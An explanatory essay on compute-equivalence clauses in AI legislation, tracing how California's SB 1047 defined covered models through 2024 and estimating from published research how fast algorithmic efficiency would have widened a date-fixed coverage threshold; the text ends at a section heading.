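# Compute-equivalence clauses in AI law and the widening coverage that algorithmic efficiency brings

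## What a compute-equivalence clause says, and the California bill that had one

A compute-equivalence clause extends the duties in an AI law or bill to models trained with less computation than its compute threshold, if they perform as well as a model trained above it. A compute threshold places duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a stated amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which President Biden used in his executive order on AI. Developers above that threshold had to report to the Secretary of Commerce (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

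Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. But legislators worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models, measure ability more directly. Compute becomes a less reliable guide to benchmark scores over time because algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that better methods and data let developers reach a given score with less training compute. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

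A threshold based only on training compute can miss models as capable as those it covers. Suppose one developer spends 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model, and two years later another matches its scores with 4 × 10^25. If the first model was dangerous enough to regulate, the second presumably is too, but only the first exceeds the threshold. An equivalence clause also covers models that match the performance of a model above the threshold. Part of the controversy over such clauses concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall the published copies, which makes some safety duties, such as keeping the ability to shut a model down, hard to apply.

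The drafter of such a clause has to choose a reference model (the model, possibly hypothetical, whose performance sets the level) and a way of comparing other models with it. The drafter must also decide whether to tie the reference to a particular year. In the California bill, two words determined whether it was tied to one.

### The definition from February to April 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its duties fell on developers of a "covered model", and most later arguments about the bill's reach concern how Wiener and his colleagues defined that term.

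The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model that met either of two criteria. The first was that the developer had trained the model with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024", or that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks" commonly used for leading models. Industry best practice and standard-setting organisations were to determine whether performance was similar. The second criterion covered models with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but "otherwise similar general capability".

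This was loose drafting. The draft doesn't say what "similar performance" is similar to, though it presumably means the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The second criterion refers to a "relevant threshold" on a benchmark, but the draft sets no benchmark score. The compute test itself includes the words "in 2024", so read literally, it counts only training done in that year. A far larger model trained in 2025 would then have been covered, if at all, only by the "similar performance" wording.

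Wiener amended the bill on March 20. The next version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on April 8, marks its changes, so it also shows the March wording of the compute test. The two routes into coverage were by then in separate paragraphs. Paragraph (f)(1) was the compute test, which in March still ended with "in 2024". Paragraph (f)(2) was the equivalence clause. It covered a model trained with compute "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", as judged on benchmarks of general performance. Judging by the April 8 markup, (f)(2) appears to have read the same in March. The February criterion about models that fall short on one benchmark was gone.

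Under (f)(2), a developer would have had to apply the test before training, when its first duties began, by asking what performance one could reasonably expect from the planned amount of compute. The test concerned general performance, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre elsewhere would not have met it. The drafters named no benchmarks and referred only to those "commonly used" for state-of-the-art models, a set that changes as models reach high scores on old tests and researchers write harder ones. When Wiener introduced the bill, nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, as far as anyone outside the companies believed, so developers would have had to judge similarity to a hypothetical model they could not run.

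### The footnote about "in 2024"

The California Senate Judiciary Committee took up the March version on April 2. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), paraphrased the definition as covering a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or one that "can reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities", and mentioned no year. A footnote explained that earlier amendments had left in some language "intended to be taken out", and that Wiener had agreed to remove "in 2024" from Section 22602(f)(1).

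Someone who reads only the analysis could easily conclude that the legislature was about to take the date out of the equivalence clause. The difference is large, and a little arithmetic makes it plain. Let *e* stand for the factor by which a later year's methods stretch each unit of compute, compared with 2024, so that a later model trained with *C* FLOP performs like a 2024 model trained with *C* × *e*. (One number for all kinds of progress is a simplification, but it is enough here.)

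With a dated reference, the performance level is fixed at that of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 2024 methods, so the compute needed to reach it falls as methods improve. A later model reaches that level when *C* exceeds 10^26 / *e*. If methods become four times as efficient, the law covers a developer above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the clause gives no date, the natural reading is that the reference model uses the methods current when the clause is applied. Its performance then also rises, to that of a model trained with 10^26 × *e* FLOP using 2024 methods. The *e* appears on both sides and cancels, so a developer with ordinary methods is covered only above 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the compute test. An undated clause would still guard against evasion, because it would cover a developer whose methods were well ahead of everyone else's or one who had distilled a larger model,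 but it would not steadily extend to smaller models as the whole field improved.

The Legislature made the deletion only in the paragraph that the footnote named. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the committee voted 9 to 0 on April 2 to pass the bill as amended, and the Senate adopted the amendments on April 8. The April 8 text struck "in 2024" from the compute test but kept it in the equivalence clause. The next version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on April 16, also kept the date in the equivalence clause. The compute test therefore covered a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in any year, while the equivalence clause still referred to 2024.

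It is harder to establish whether Wiener's office wanted the second date for its long-run effect. Staff who had just searched the definition for a stray "in 2024" could hardly have missed the other one a few lines below, which suggests that they meant to keep it. But the footnote is about a leftover phrase in another paragraph, and it would be a stretch to infer from it that they intended coverage to widen.

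### What the developer of a covered model owed

In the spring version of the bill, the developer of a covered model had duties that began before training. The developer first had to consider whether it could rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. The harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other threats of comparable severity. An ability that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) also counted.

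A developer who could not rule this out had to do the following before training, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists them:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, in proportion to the risk;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and from a new state Frontier Model Division, along with industry best practice;
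- write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards, give the Division a copy, and review it every year;
- hold off training altogether if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

After training, the developer had to test the model for hazardous capability. If it still could not rule that out, it needed reasonable safeguards against the model's use for critical harm before release, and it had to hold the model back if the remaining risk was unreasonable. A senior officer had to certify compliance annually, and the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. Courts could order the model shut down or deleted if harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat to public safety.

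Companies that rent out large computing clusters had duties too. They had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and assess whether the customer intended to deploy one. Under a dated reference, the compute needed to train a covered model falls over time, so the number of customers an operator had to check would have grown along with the number of covered models.

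These are heavy obligations for a small company, but the drafters gave developers a way to avoid most of them. In the February text this was a "positive safety determination", and every developer of a covered model had to decide before training whether it could make one. On April 16 the California Legislature renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A covered model qualified if its developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and allowance for later modifications. The developer could make this judgment before training, by comparison with models already known to be harmless, or afterwards, on the basis of tests. In both cases it had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury if it made the claim before training. A developer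 that made a mistaken pre-training claim in good faith could stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until it had met the other duties.

The exemption matters for judging the equivalence clause because a developer whose model was covered for matching the reference could still have to do little beyond the paperwork of showing that the model was safe. The bill's supporters emphasized this. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or no new duties, and that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the hazardous capabilities.

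Most people who work with open-weight models had a different protection, because the main safety duties fell on the developer of a "nonderivative" model. A derivative model was a copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software, but not a model trained independently. A programmer who downloaded a published model and adapted it therefore did not have those duties. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* says that for someone who builds on Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, "the safety question is Meta's issue". This moved the burden to whoever trained the original. The spring drafts set no limit on how much further training a later user could do before the model stopped being the first developer's responsibility, so a company publishing a model might reasonably have asked why it should answer for a stranger's expensive retraining of it.

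The definition of hazardous capability had a less obvious problem. Developers had to compare the help their model gave with what people could do without any covered model. If widely available older models had become covered, the comparison would have left them out, and a new model that added nothing to what people could already do might still have counted as hazardous. The equivalence clause would have made this worse each year by covering more of the models already in circulation.

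### June 2024: a cost floor replaces equivalence

The Senate passed the bill on May 21, 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), with the dated equivalence clause still in it. The Assembly's June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed the clause, replacing both paragraphs of the spring definition with a single test. A covered model was now one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, if that much compute would also cost more than $100 million at "average market prices of cloud compute as reasonably assessed by the developer". The dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026.

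Wiener made the change to answer two worries, according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Critics expected many models to pass 10^26 FLOP before long. They also feared that the words "similar or greater performance" would over time "ensnare smaller models" of similar general capability, even models that did strictly worse on any given benchmark. The minimum cost addresses the first worry, and dropping the clause addresses the second, that coverage would widen.

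The detail about models that do worse on a given benchmark fits the February draft better than the version the Senate had passed, since the criterion about falling short on "a specific benchmark" had been out of the bill for about two months. Some of the opposition in June may still have been directed at the first version. The main fear was still accurate, because with a reference point fixed to a date, smaller models would have come under the bill as methods improved, without another vote.

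The spring version of the definition joined its two tests with "or", so a model that met either one was covered. The June version joined them with "and", so a model had to meet both. At the time this made little practical difference to the compute threshold. Akin's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note from February, had estimated that a 10^26 FLOP model would cost over $100 million to train, and Foley & Lardner still treated the two figures as roughly equivalent in July.

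The two thresholds would not have stayed equivalent for long. If the market price of compute halves from $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26, and a developer can train with nearly twice the old limit before the bill applies. The cost floor thus works in the opposite direction from the old clause. Falling prices raise the amount of compute a developer may use without being covered, and better algorithms raise what a developer can achieve with that compute. Under the April text, the capability of the strongest uncovered model was fixed at about the 2024 reference level, whereas under the June text it would rise every year. A cost floor protects small developers very well, regardless of what their models can do.

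Using market prices closed one obvious loophole. A company that owns its chips, or gets a discount from a cloud provider, may spend well under $100 million on a run that would cost an ordinary customer more than that. The June test does not depend on what the company actually paid, but it leaves the first estimate to the developer, who has some incentive to make it low.

The same amendments dealt with two of the problems described above. A model no longer counted as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and above it the original developer was no longer responsible for the result. The amendments also changed the baseline for hazardous capability to a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so help that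 people could already get from an exempt model would no longer count against a new one. The exemption also became a little easier to claim. The developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capability, and the drafters specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

### The Assembly's last changes and the veto

In summer 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that removed the limited duty exemption and let the Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as enrolled on September 3, has no such exemption. A developer above the threshold owed the main duties, including the shutdown capability and the protocol, even if it could show that its model was harmless. By then this could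 affect only developers spending more than $100 million on a training run or more than $10 million on a large fine-tuning run, which partly explains why the loss was tolerable. If the Assembly had removed the exemption while the equivalence clause was still in the bill, the developer of every model that caught up with the 2024 reference would have owed all the duties, with no way to show that its model deserved fewer.

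The enrolled text also dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Developers would have answered to the Attorney General, published a redacted copy of their safety protocol, and hired an independent auditor each year from 2026.

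The final bill gave the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, the power to update the two compute figures, one for initial training and one for fine-tuning. The agency had to issue regulations resetting them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. The agency was to consider the compute used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, comparable federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. If the agency adopted no new regulations, the old figures stayed in force.

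The agency's power to change the compute figure could have done little to replace the equivalence clause. If the agency saw dangerous abilities in smaller models, it could lower the figure to try to reach them, but every covered model still had to cost more than $100 million, a floor set in the statute that the agency couldn't change. Once 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million, any model above the cost floor has already used more than 10^26 FLOP, so lowering the compute figure would not cover any more models. The agency could have raised the figure to release some models from coverage, but it would have needed the legislature to change the floor to cover cheaper models with dangerous abilities.

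The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no version of the definition took effect.

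## How falling training costs widen the clause, and how fast

How fast the dated clause in the spring 2024 drafts would have widened depends on how fast the compute needed to match its reference model falls. Suppose that better methods and data cut that compute by the same factor, *g*, every year. A developer then needs 10^26 / *g* FLOP after one year and 10^26 / *g*^2 after two, and after *t* years the smallest training run that the clause covers is

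C(*t*) = 10^26 / *g*^*t*

This is the earlier calculation with *e* = *g*^*t*.

The formula describes a developer who uses the best methods of the day. A developer with older methods or poorer data needs more compute to match the reference, so the clause might cover one of two runs of the same size and not the other. C(*t*) is the size of the smallest run the clause would cover at time *t*, and the clause would reach most developers somewhat later than the formula implies.

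Cheaper hardware does not change C(*t*), because the clause compares performance, not spending, but it does change who can afford a covered run. If each year a dollar buys *h* times as much computation as it did the year before, the cost of the smallest covered run falls by a factor of *g* × *h* a year. Starting from $100 million, roughly Akin's 2024 estimate for a 10^26 FLOP run, that cost falls to $100 million / (*g* × *h*)^*t* after *t* years.

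Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, provides a reasonably good figure for *h*. It divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The institute's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives the same rate. With *h* = 1.49, the results are as follows for four values of *g*, each corresponding to a published estimate discussed below.

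| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Time for the compute needed to halve | Smallest covered run after two years | Cost of that run | Years until the smallest covered run costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $5.0 million | 6.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.25 million | 4.2 |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | $176,000 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $12,500 | just over 2 |

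Two years after the reference date, if training costs fall at the slowest rate, the clause still applies only to companies with millions of dollars to spend. At the fastest rate, a determined individual could raise enough money to train a model that the clause covers.

Using 1.49 for *h* could put the estimated date of the $10,000 run out by several months, but an error in *g* can put it out by years. Setting *h* to 1.4 gives 6.4, 4.3, 3.0 and 2.1 years in the last column, and even the older estimate in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, moves the slowest case only to 6.8 years. Epoch AI's figure is an imperfect fit here because it uses purchase prices and the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, whereas a small developer usually rents chips and gets less than peak speed out of them. The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose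 about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020. After two years at that rate, the largest runs are 25 times bigger. If *g* is 6, the smallest covered run is also 36 times smaller, so the ratio between the largest and smallest covered runs has grown by a factor of 900. Only the 36-fold drop comes from the equivalence clause. A plain compute threshold also covers more models as developers scale up, but its lower edge stays at 10^26.

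### What researchers have measured

The value of *g* is much harder to pin down. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, supply the longest record. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on a simple test: how well the model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

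L = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then added the effect of time. Each year of progress multiplies a model's "effective" size and "effective" data by constant factors, so a model from 2020 behaves like a larger one from 2015. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates together give the growth in effective compute. The fit implied that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This makes *g* about 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Under the clause, the smallest covered run after two years would therefore be between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

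This history covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not later fine-tuning or the prompting techniques that make a finished model perform better. Fine-tuning and prompting matter a great deal on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models, which the California clause referred to. So 3 is probably too low for *g* here, even if it is right for pre-training.

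Ho also led a newer attempt that does use such benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to deal with the fact that most benchmarks become useless within a year or two, once every good model scores near the top. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

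C = k ln F + b

Here *k* is how much capability grows with more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same *C* with *g* = exp(Δ*b* / *k*) times less compute. Ho and Denain's group estimated *k* within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. For frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives *g* = exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

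The result depends heavily on which LLaMA family is used. The first family gives a yearly factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the plausible range across all three is 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also calculated the rate using the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, and got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Since the clause's lower edge depends on the most efficient developers, 9 may be the better central figure. In either case, the estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models.

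A more direct method skips the equation. It takes a benchmark score, lists each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and measures how fast the compute falls along the list. An informal calculation of this kind covers models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using published estimates of training compute and the Intelligence Index, a score that the company Artificial Analysis built from ten benchmarks. Across score levels, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average with weights that the analyst chose by hand, mostly favouring levels with more data, gave a factor of nearly 60. The last two rows of the table show these figures.

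The estimates behind those two numbers vary enormously. One score level gave a yearly fall of about 2 times and another gave 30,000 times, which is not a credible rate of algorithmic progress. The analyst described the work as quick and possibly mistaken, and personally expected a fall of 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues used a similar method to check their main result and got a median of about 10 times a year, with values from 2 to 400, but considered it unreliable. Simple comparisons between individual models also point to fast progress. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute. The later model scored higher when it could reason at length before answering, and the two scored similarly as base models, before further training. A tenfold fall in seven and a half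 months is a rate of about 40 times a year, though a single pair from one company could easily be unrepresentative.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, came at the question through prices. They worked out what it cost to run three benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics and software engineering, on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of a given score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. Some of that fall came from competition between sellers and some from better chips. To remove the first, Gundlach's group looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which therefore sell at thin margins. To remove the second, they divided by Rahman's estimate of hardware progress. About 3 times a year remained, which they attribute to algorithms. (If hardware improved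 at 49 percent a year instead of Rahman's 30, the remainder is nearer 2.6.)

That factor of 3 is about the cost of using a model, while the clause is about the compute used to train one. Either can fall faster than the other. For example, a developer might use more training compute to get a small model that is cheap to run, which would lower only the price of use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with the halving time of 8 months from 2012–2023 and a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of an improvement of about 4 times a year. All three come to a halving time of 6 to 8 months, but they measure different things over different periods, so their agreement may be partly luck.

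### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from using one name for two different quantities. Progress at the frontier is how much better a leading company's models would become if its compute stayed the same and only its methods improved. Catching up is how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls after somebody has reached it. Catching up should be quicker, because the follower knows that the level is attainable, can read about the methods, and can train on the earlier model's outputs.

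A dated clause depends on catching up, since its level is an old one by design, and this supports the higher estimates. But some of the catching up that the direct method records isn't relevant to the California clause, because the first company to reach a score has often done so wastefully, with a great deal of compute and middling methods. In the informal calculation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in its score band. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in the same band but had a much lower compute estimate. A week's research didn't produce that drop. The bill's reference model was hypothetical, and a court or regulator would presumably have pictured it using good 2024 methods, which would have left less waste for followers to remove.

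Errors in the data push the same way. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from limited information. The direct method uses the model with the lowest compute at each score, so an estimate that is far too low sets the trend, while one that is far too high usually has no effect. When the analyst dropped Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from nearly 60 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which is one reason to trust 16 more than 60.

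Benchmark tuning also inflates the estimates. Developers of newer models have had longer to train for particular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so a 2025 model may have less general ability than a 2023 model with the same score. This makes the high estimates misleading as a guide to danger. It is less clear that they mislead about whom the clause covers, because the clause defined performance by benchmarks, and a developer would base its expectations for a planned run on the scores of similar runs, which also reflect tuning.

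With reasoning training, part of the apparent fall in training compute is a transfer of compute from training to use. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, companies have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. This raises scores a lot for modest extra training, but the model then uses more compute to answer each question. As an indication of the transfer's size, Gundlach and colleagues found that performance on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, improved at about half the usual speed when they held the cost of running the test fixed. The cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

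The April 2024 text did not mention compute at the time of use. If people normally tested models by letting them think for an hour, a developer presumably could not have avoided coverage by arguing that its model matched the reference only under those conditions. Reasoning would therefore have counted toward coverage, and the effective *g* would have been higher than for pre-training alone. The text also has a gap that nobody could have foreseen that spring, because reasoning models arrived in the middle of the reference year. A 10^26 FLOP model "in 2024" might mean one with reasoning training or one without. Ho and Berg, in a 2025 estimate that Gundlach's group cites, equate the shift to reasoning with a tenfold gain in pre-training compute. By that estimate, if the reference lacks reasoning, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches it immediately. At a *g* of 6, reading the date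 that way adds the equivalent of more than a year's widening.

The definition of efficiency is partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI notes in an article on software progress that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change estimates by close to an order of magnitude, and that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The clause covers a model trained on better data if it performs well enough, so in principle the source of the improvement doesn't matter. It could still affect who benefits, because good public datasets help every small developer, while a company can keep its own datasets private.

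A *g* of roughly 6 to 16 looks most defensible for the first two or three years after the reference date. Pre-training alone accounts for about 3 in the historical record, and the clause would also have counted gains from fine-tuning, reasoning and distillation. Rates above 16 rely on outliers. This range puts the smallest covered run between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, which is a wide interval for a legal boundary. It is a poor guide to year five, because the assumption of a constant *g* gets weaker with time since the reference date.

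### Improvements that only help large runs

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the run, but some methods don't. Researchers call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent if it helps large runs but does little for small ones or even harms them.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the distinction on two scaled-down versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The versions had about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The researchers trained a baseline for 50,000 steps, then added one improvement at a time and counted the steps needed to reach the baseline's final error. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the baseline's steps to the improved model's, so a gain of 2 means that the improved model needed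 half the compute. Where an improved model never reached the baseline's final error, they compared the two at the best error it did reach. Layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range) and rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order) should help at every scale. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, which both make the step where a model relates words to one another more efficient, should help mainly at large scale. FlashAttention makes the same calculation run faster on a chip without reducing the number of operations.

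| Improvement | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

At the small size, the two compute-dependent methods behaved as expected, with sparse attention nearly doubling the compute needed. At the larger size both had almost caught up with the baseline, but neither beat it, so the experiment shows a shrinking penalty but no benefit. Sanderson and colleagues make less of the fact that the other methods' combined gain fell by half when the model doubled in size. Two sizes, and training runs that stopped well before the models had finished learning, are too little evidence to call that a trend, but the result does suggest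 that "compute-independent" is a loose label. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account of the project by one of its members, quotes only the combined gain of about 3.5.

The largest improvements seem to need scale. Using published literature, Sanderson's group estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and 7 to 11 times from mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a large network processes each word. They ran no experiment large enough to check either estimate.

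Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the transformer more thoroughly by comparing it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, in models of up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of typical 2023 models, and got a gain of 352 times. The transformer and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data, both of which bring gains that depend on scale, together accounted for 88 percent of the progress they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scales the total gain since 2012 was less than 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied by Ho and Besiroglu's historical estimate.

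An extrapolation across some six orders of magnitude deserves caution, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning training. Its estimate of the transformer's advantage depends on how well the LSTMs were set up, and researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers. The earlier historical work is also inconclusive, because Ho and colleagues found that versions of their equation that let the scaling exponents change predicted held-out results nearly as well as the version they chose.

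If the finding is right, coverage under a dated reference widens more slowly as the reference ages. Gundlach and Fogelson's group write the gain from a new method as a function f(C), so that a result that took *C* FLOP with the old method takes C / f(C) with the new one. When f is the same for every *C*, repeated gains give the formula at the start of this section. When f grows with *C*, each year's new methods apply to a level that already takes less compute to reach, so they reduce it by a smaller factor. Suppose a year's progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6 when the reference level takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, 5 when it takes 1.7 × 10^25, 4 at 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 at 8.3 × 10^23. The smallest covered run then shrinks every year and uses 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after four years. A constant factor of 6 would have brought it down to 7.7 × 10^22, nearly four times lower.

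The price data fit this picture. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. A score that is near the frontier in its first year will be in a low band a few years later. Other explanations are possible, such as heavier use of distillation for the most capable models, and these are again costs of use, not training.

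Gundlach and Fogelson's group also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the method used as the baseline. On their figures, a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but does not improve relative to an ordinary transformer, over which its advantage stays at a constant factor of 2. The clause's reference model would have been a transformer with 2024 methods, so a long record of gains over LSTMs is poor evidence of what happens after 2024. On this account, *g* for pre-training design could have been close to 1. Taken alone, that would be too pessimistic, because the experiments did not test improvements in data, and the Qwen comparison and the direct estimates show that training compute for fixed scores kept falling after 2023.

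Small-scale research is also likely to keep producing new methods without ever larger budgets. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half could have emerged under a limit of eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. This does not contradict the scale-dependence result, because a method developed at small scale may still deliver its gains only at large scale. Josephson concluded that compute-independent gains make compute thresholds harder to set, since significant capability might appear below whatever figure a legislature picks.

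### Compute that the formula leaves out

C(*t*) counts the operations in one training run, but a developer may have relied on many others. Distillation is the clearest case. Suppose someone uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to distil another company's 10^26 FLOP model into a smaller one that scores about as well. The second run uses less than 1/300 of the compute, but it would not have worked without the first. Ho and colleagues therefore left models they knew to be distilled out of their main estimate, which was meant to measure the effect of compute in the final run alone.

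Leaving distilled models out makes sense when measuring progress at the frontier, since nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. It makes less sense when forecasting what the clause will cover. By the time anyone applies a 2024 reference in 2027, developers will be learning from more capable models, and the clause would cover a distilled model on its performance, however it was made. Excluding these models therefore makes *g* too low for that purpose, but including them makes the $10,000 figure in the table misleading, because it is the price of the last step in a process that somebody else has largely paid for. It is also often impossible to tell from public information whether a developer used distillation.

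The final run is also only part of a developer's own spending. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, while Meta used 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1-405B, which performs about as well or slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat the elevenfold difference as a rough sign of better methods, but mention doubts about whether DeepSeek's numbers are reliable. Even if they are, DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run, as Josephson says. It leaves out preliminary experiments, failed runs, data collection and salaries, which could easily be the larger share for a company that has to discover its methods. Most published estimates also cover only pre-training, so they omit the compute used for later reinforcement learning. That omission mattered little when later training was a small fraction of the total, but it matters more for recent reasoning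 models.

A follower can skip much of this by using published methods and public data. Barnett found that the compute behind the more demanding innovations doubled each year, but anyone who reads the resulting paper can use the innovation without repeating that work. So for companies that do their own research, the total cost of reaching an old level has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of the final run, while for those that copy, the two have probably fallen at closer to the same pace. If frontier companies published less, or stopped outsiders from training on their models' outputs, *g* for everybody else would drop. Open-weight models limit the effect of such restrictions, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep distilling from it.

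## The case that widening coverage is a defect

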